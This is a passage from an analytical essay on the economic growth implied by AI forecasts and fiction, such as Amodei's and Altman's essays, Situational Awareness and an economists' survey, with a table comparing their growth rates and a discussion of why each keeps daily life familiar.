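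Cunningham's reply about bottlenecks is weaker. He argues that if some task still holds back production, machines cannot yet do everything, so AGI has not arrived. That is true by his definition, but the survey asked about machines that surpass people at *most* tasks, and the remaining tasks could matter a great deal. Under the strict elasticity, automating three quarters of all work would multiply output by about seven, which is about 10 percent growth a year if spread over 2030 to 2050. An economist who believes in strong bottlenecks therefore has good reason to expect growth far below 25 percent, but would need another reason to expect only 3.5 percent.

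Cunningham notes that people's preference for human service would affect who earns the income, while factories kept doubling their output of everything else. As the haircut example shows, the preference could still slow the growth of measured GDP if people spent most of their money on those services. This may be the best defense of the economists' number, but Karger and colleagues do not report it among the economists' main reasons.

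### Which mismatches can be excused?

| Text | Growth it gives | Implied size of the economy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | 20%, in poorer countries only | 2.5 times after 5 years, 6.2 after 10 | Some countries get richer than the rate allows |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | 10–20% | 2.6 to 6.2 times after 10 years | Compares future fortunes with today's GDP |
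| *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* | 5% in 2031–32, then a thousandfold rise in manufacturing by 2040 | 3 to 170 times by 2040 | Cheap credit and rather poor trillionaires |
| *Situational Awareness* | 30% or more | At least 14 times after 10 years | Hardly any daily life to compare |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | None | None | Its examples fit any growth rate |
| Karger and colleagues, "rapid" scenario | 3.5% (economists) | 2.4 times from 2025 to 2050 | Growth too slow for the machines |

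Familiar daily life is most plausible in a story that covers only a few years. At 25 percent growth, the economy roughly doubles in three years, and most people would still live in the same home and know the same people. This reasoning applies to "City of Sparks", which is set in 2030, to *AI 2027*, whose month-by-month account stops in late 2027 before it splits into two endings, and to the Anthropic economists' scenarios, which end in 2030. It does not justify calm bond markets, because lenders would raise interest rates as soon as they expected the growth. It also does not justify familiar daily life after fifteen years of robots or in a forecast for 2050.

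Growth may also go mostly to investment or to a few owners. L Rudolf L openly assumes this and shows where the output goes, which makes most people's modest lives in the scenario credible. The same explanation fits part of Amodei's 2026 essay, where he worries that Silicon Valley could become a separate economy running at a different speed from everywhere else. It doesn't fit his 2024 essay, where he hopes growth will reach the poorest households.

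The constancy of love, play and friendship explains why Altman writes about swimming in lakes and Amodei about playing video games. Both men are answering people who fear that life will lose its meaning, and their answers would be reasonable at any growth rate. But this constancy doesn't explain what either man says about jobs.

Writers also need a setting their readers recognize. In "City of Sparks", robots build a school although AI tutors could teach the children anywhere, and Joe Smith runs a plumbing business in a world about to cover the Sahara with machines. Amodei admits to a similar choice, which is harder to excuse in an executive's forecast than in fiction. He avoided a science-fiction tone because he thinks it makes readers take the subject less seriously, and he expected some readers to find his essay tame. He adds that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that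 society can absorb without extreme turbulence. He describes the fastest growth only in poorer countries, so by that standard growth of 25 percent everywhere would be too fast.
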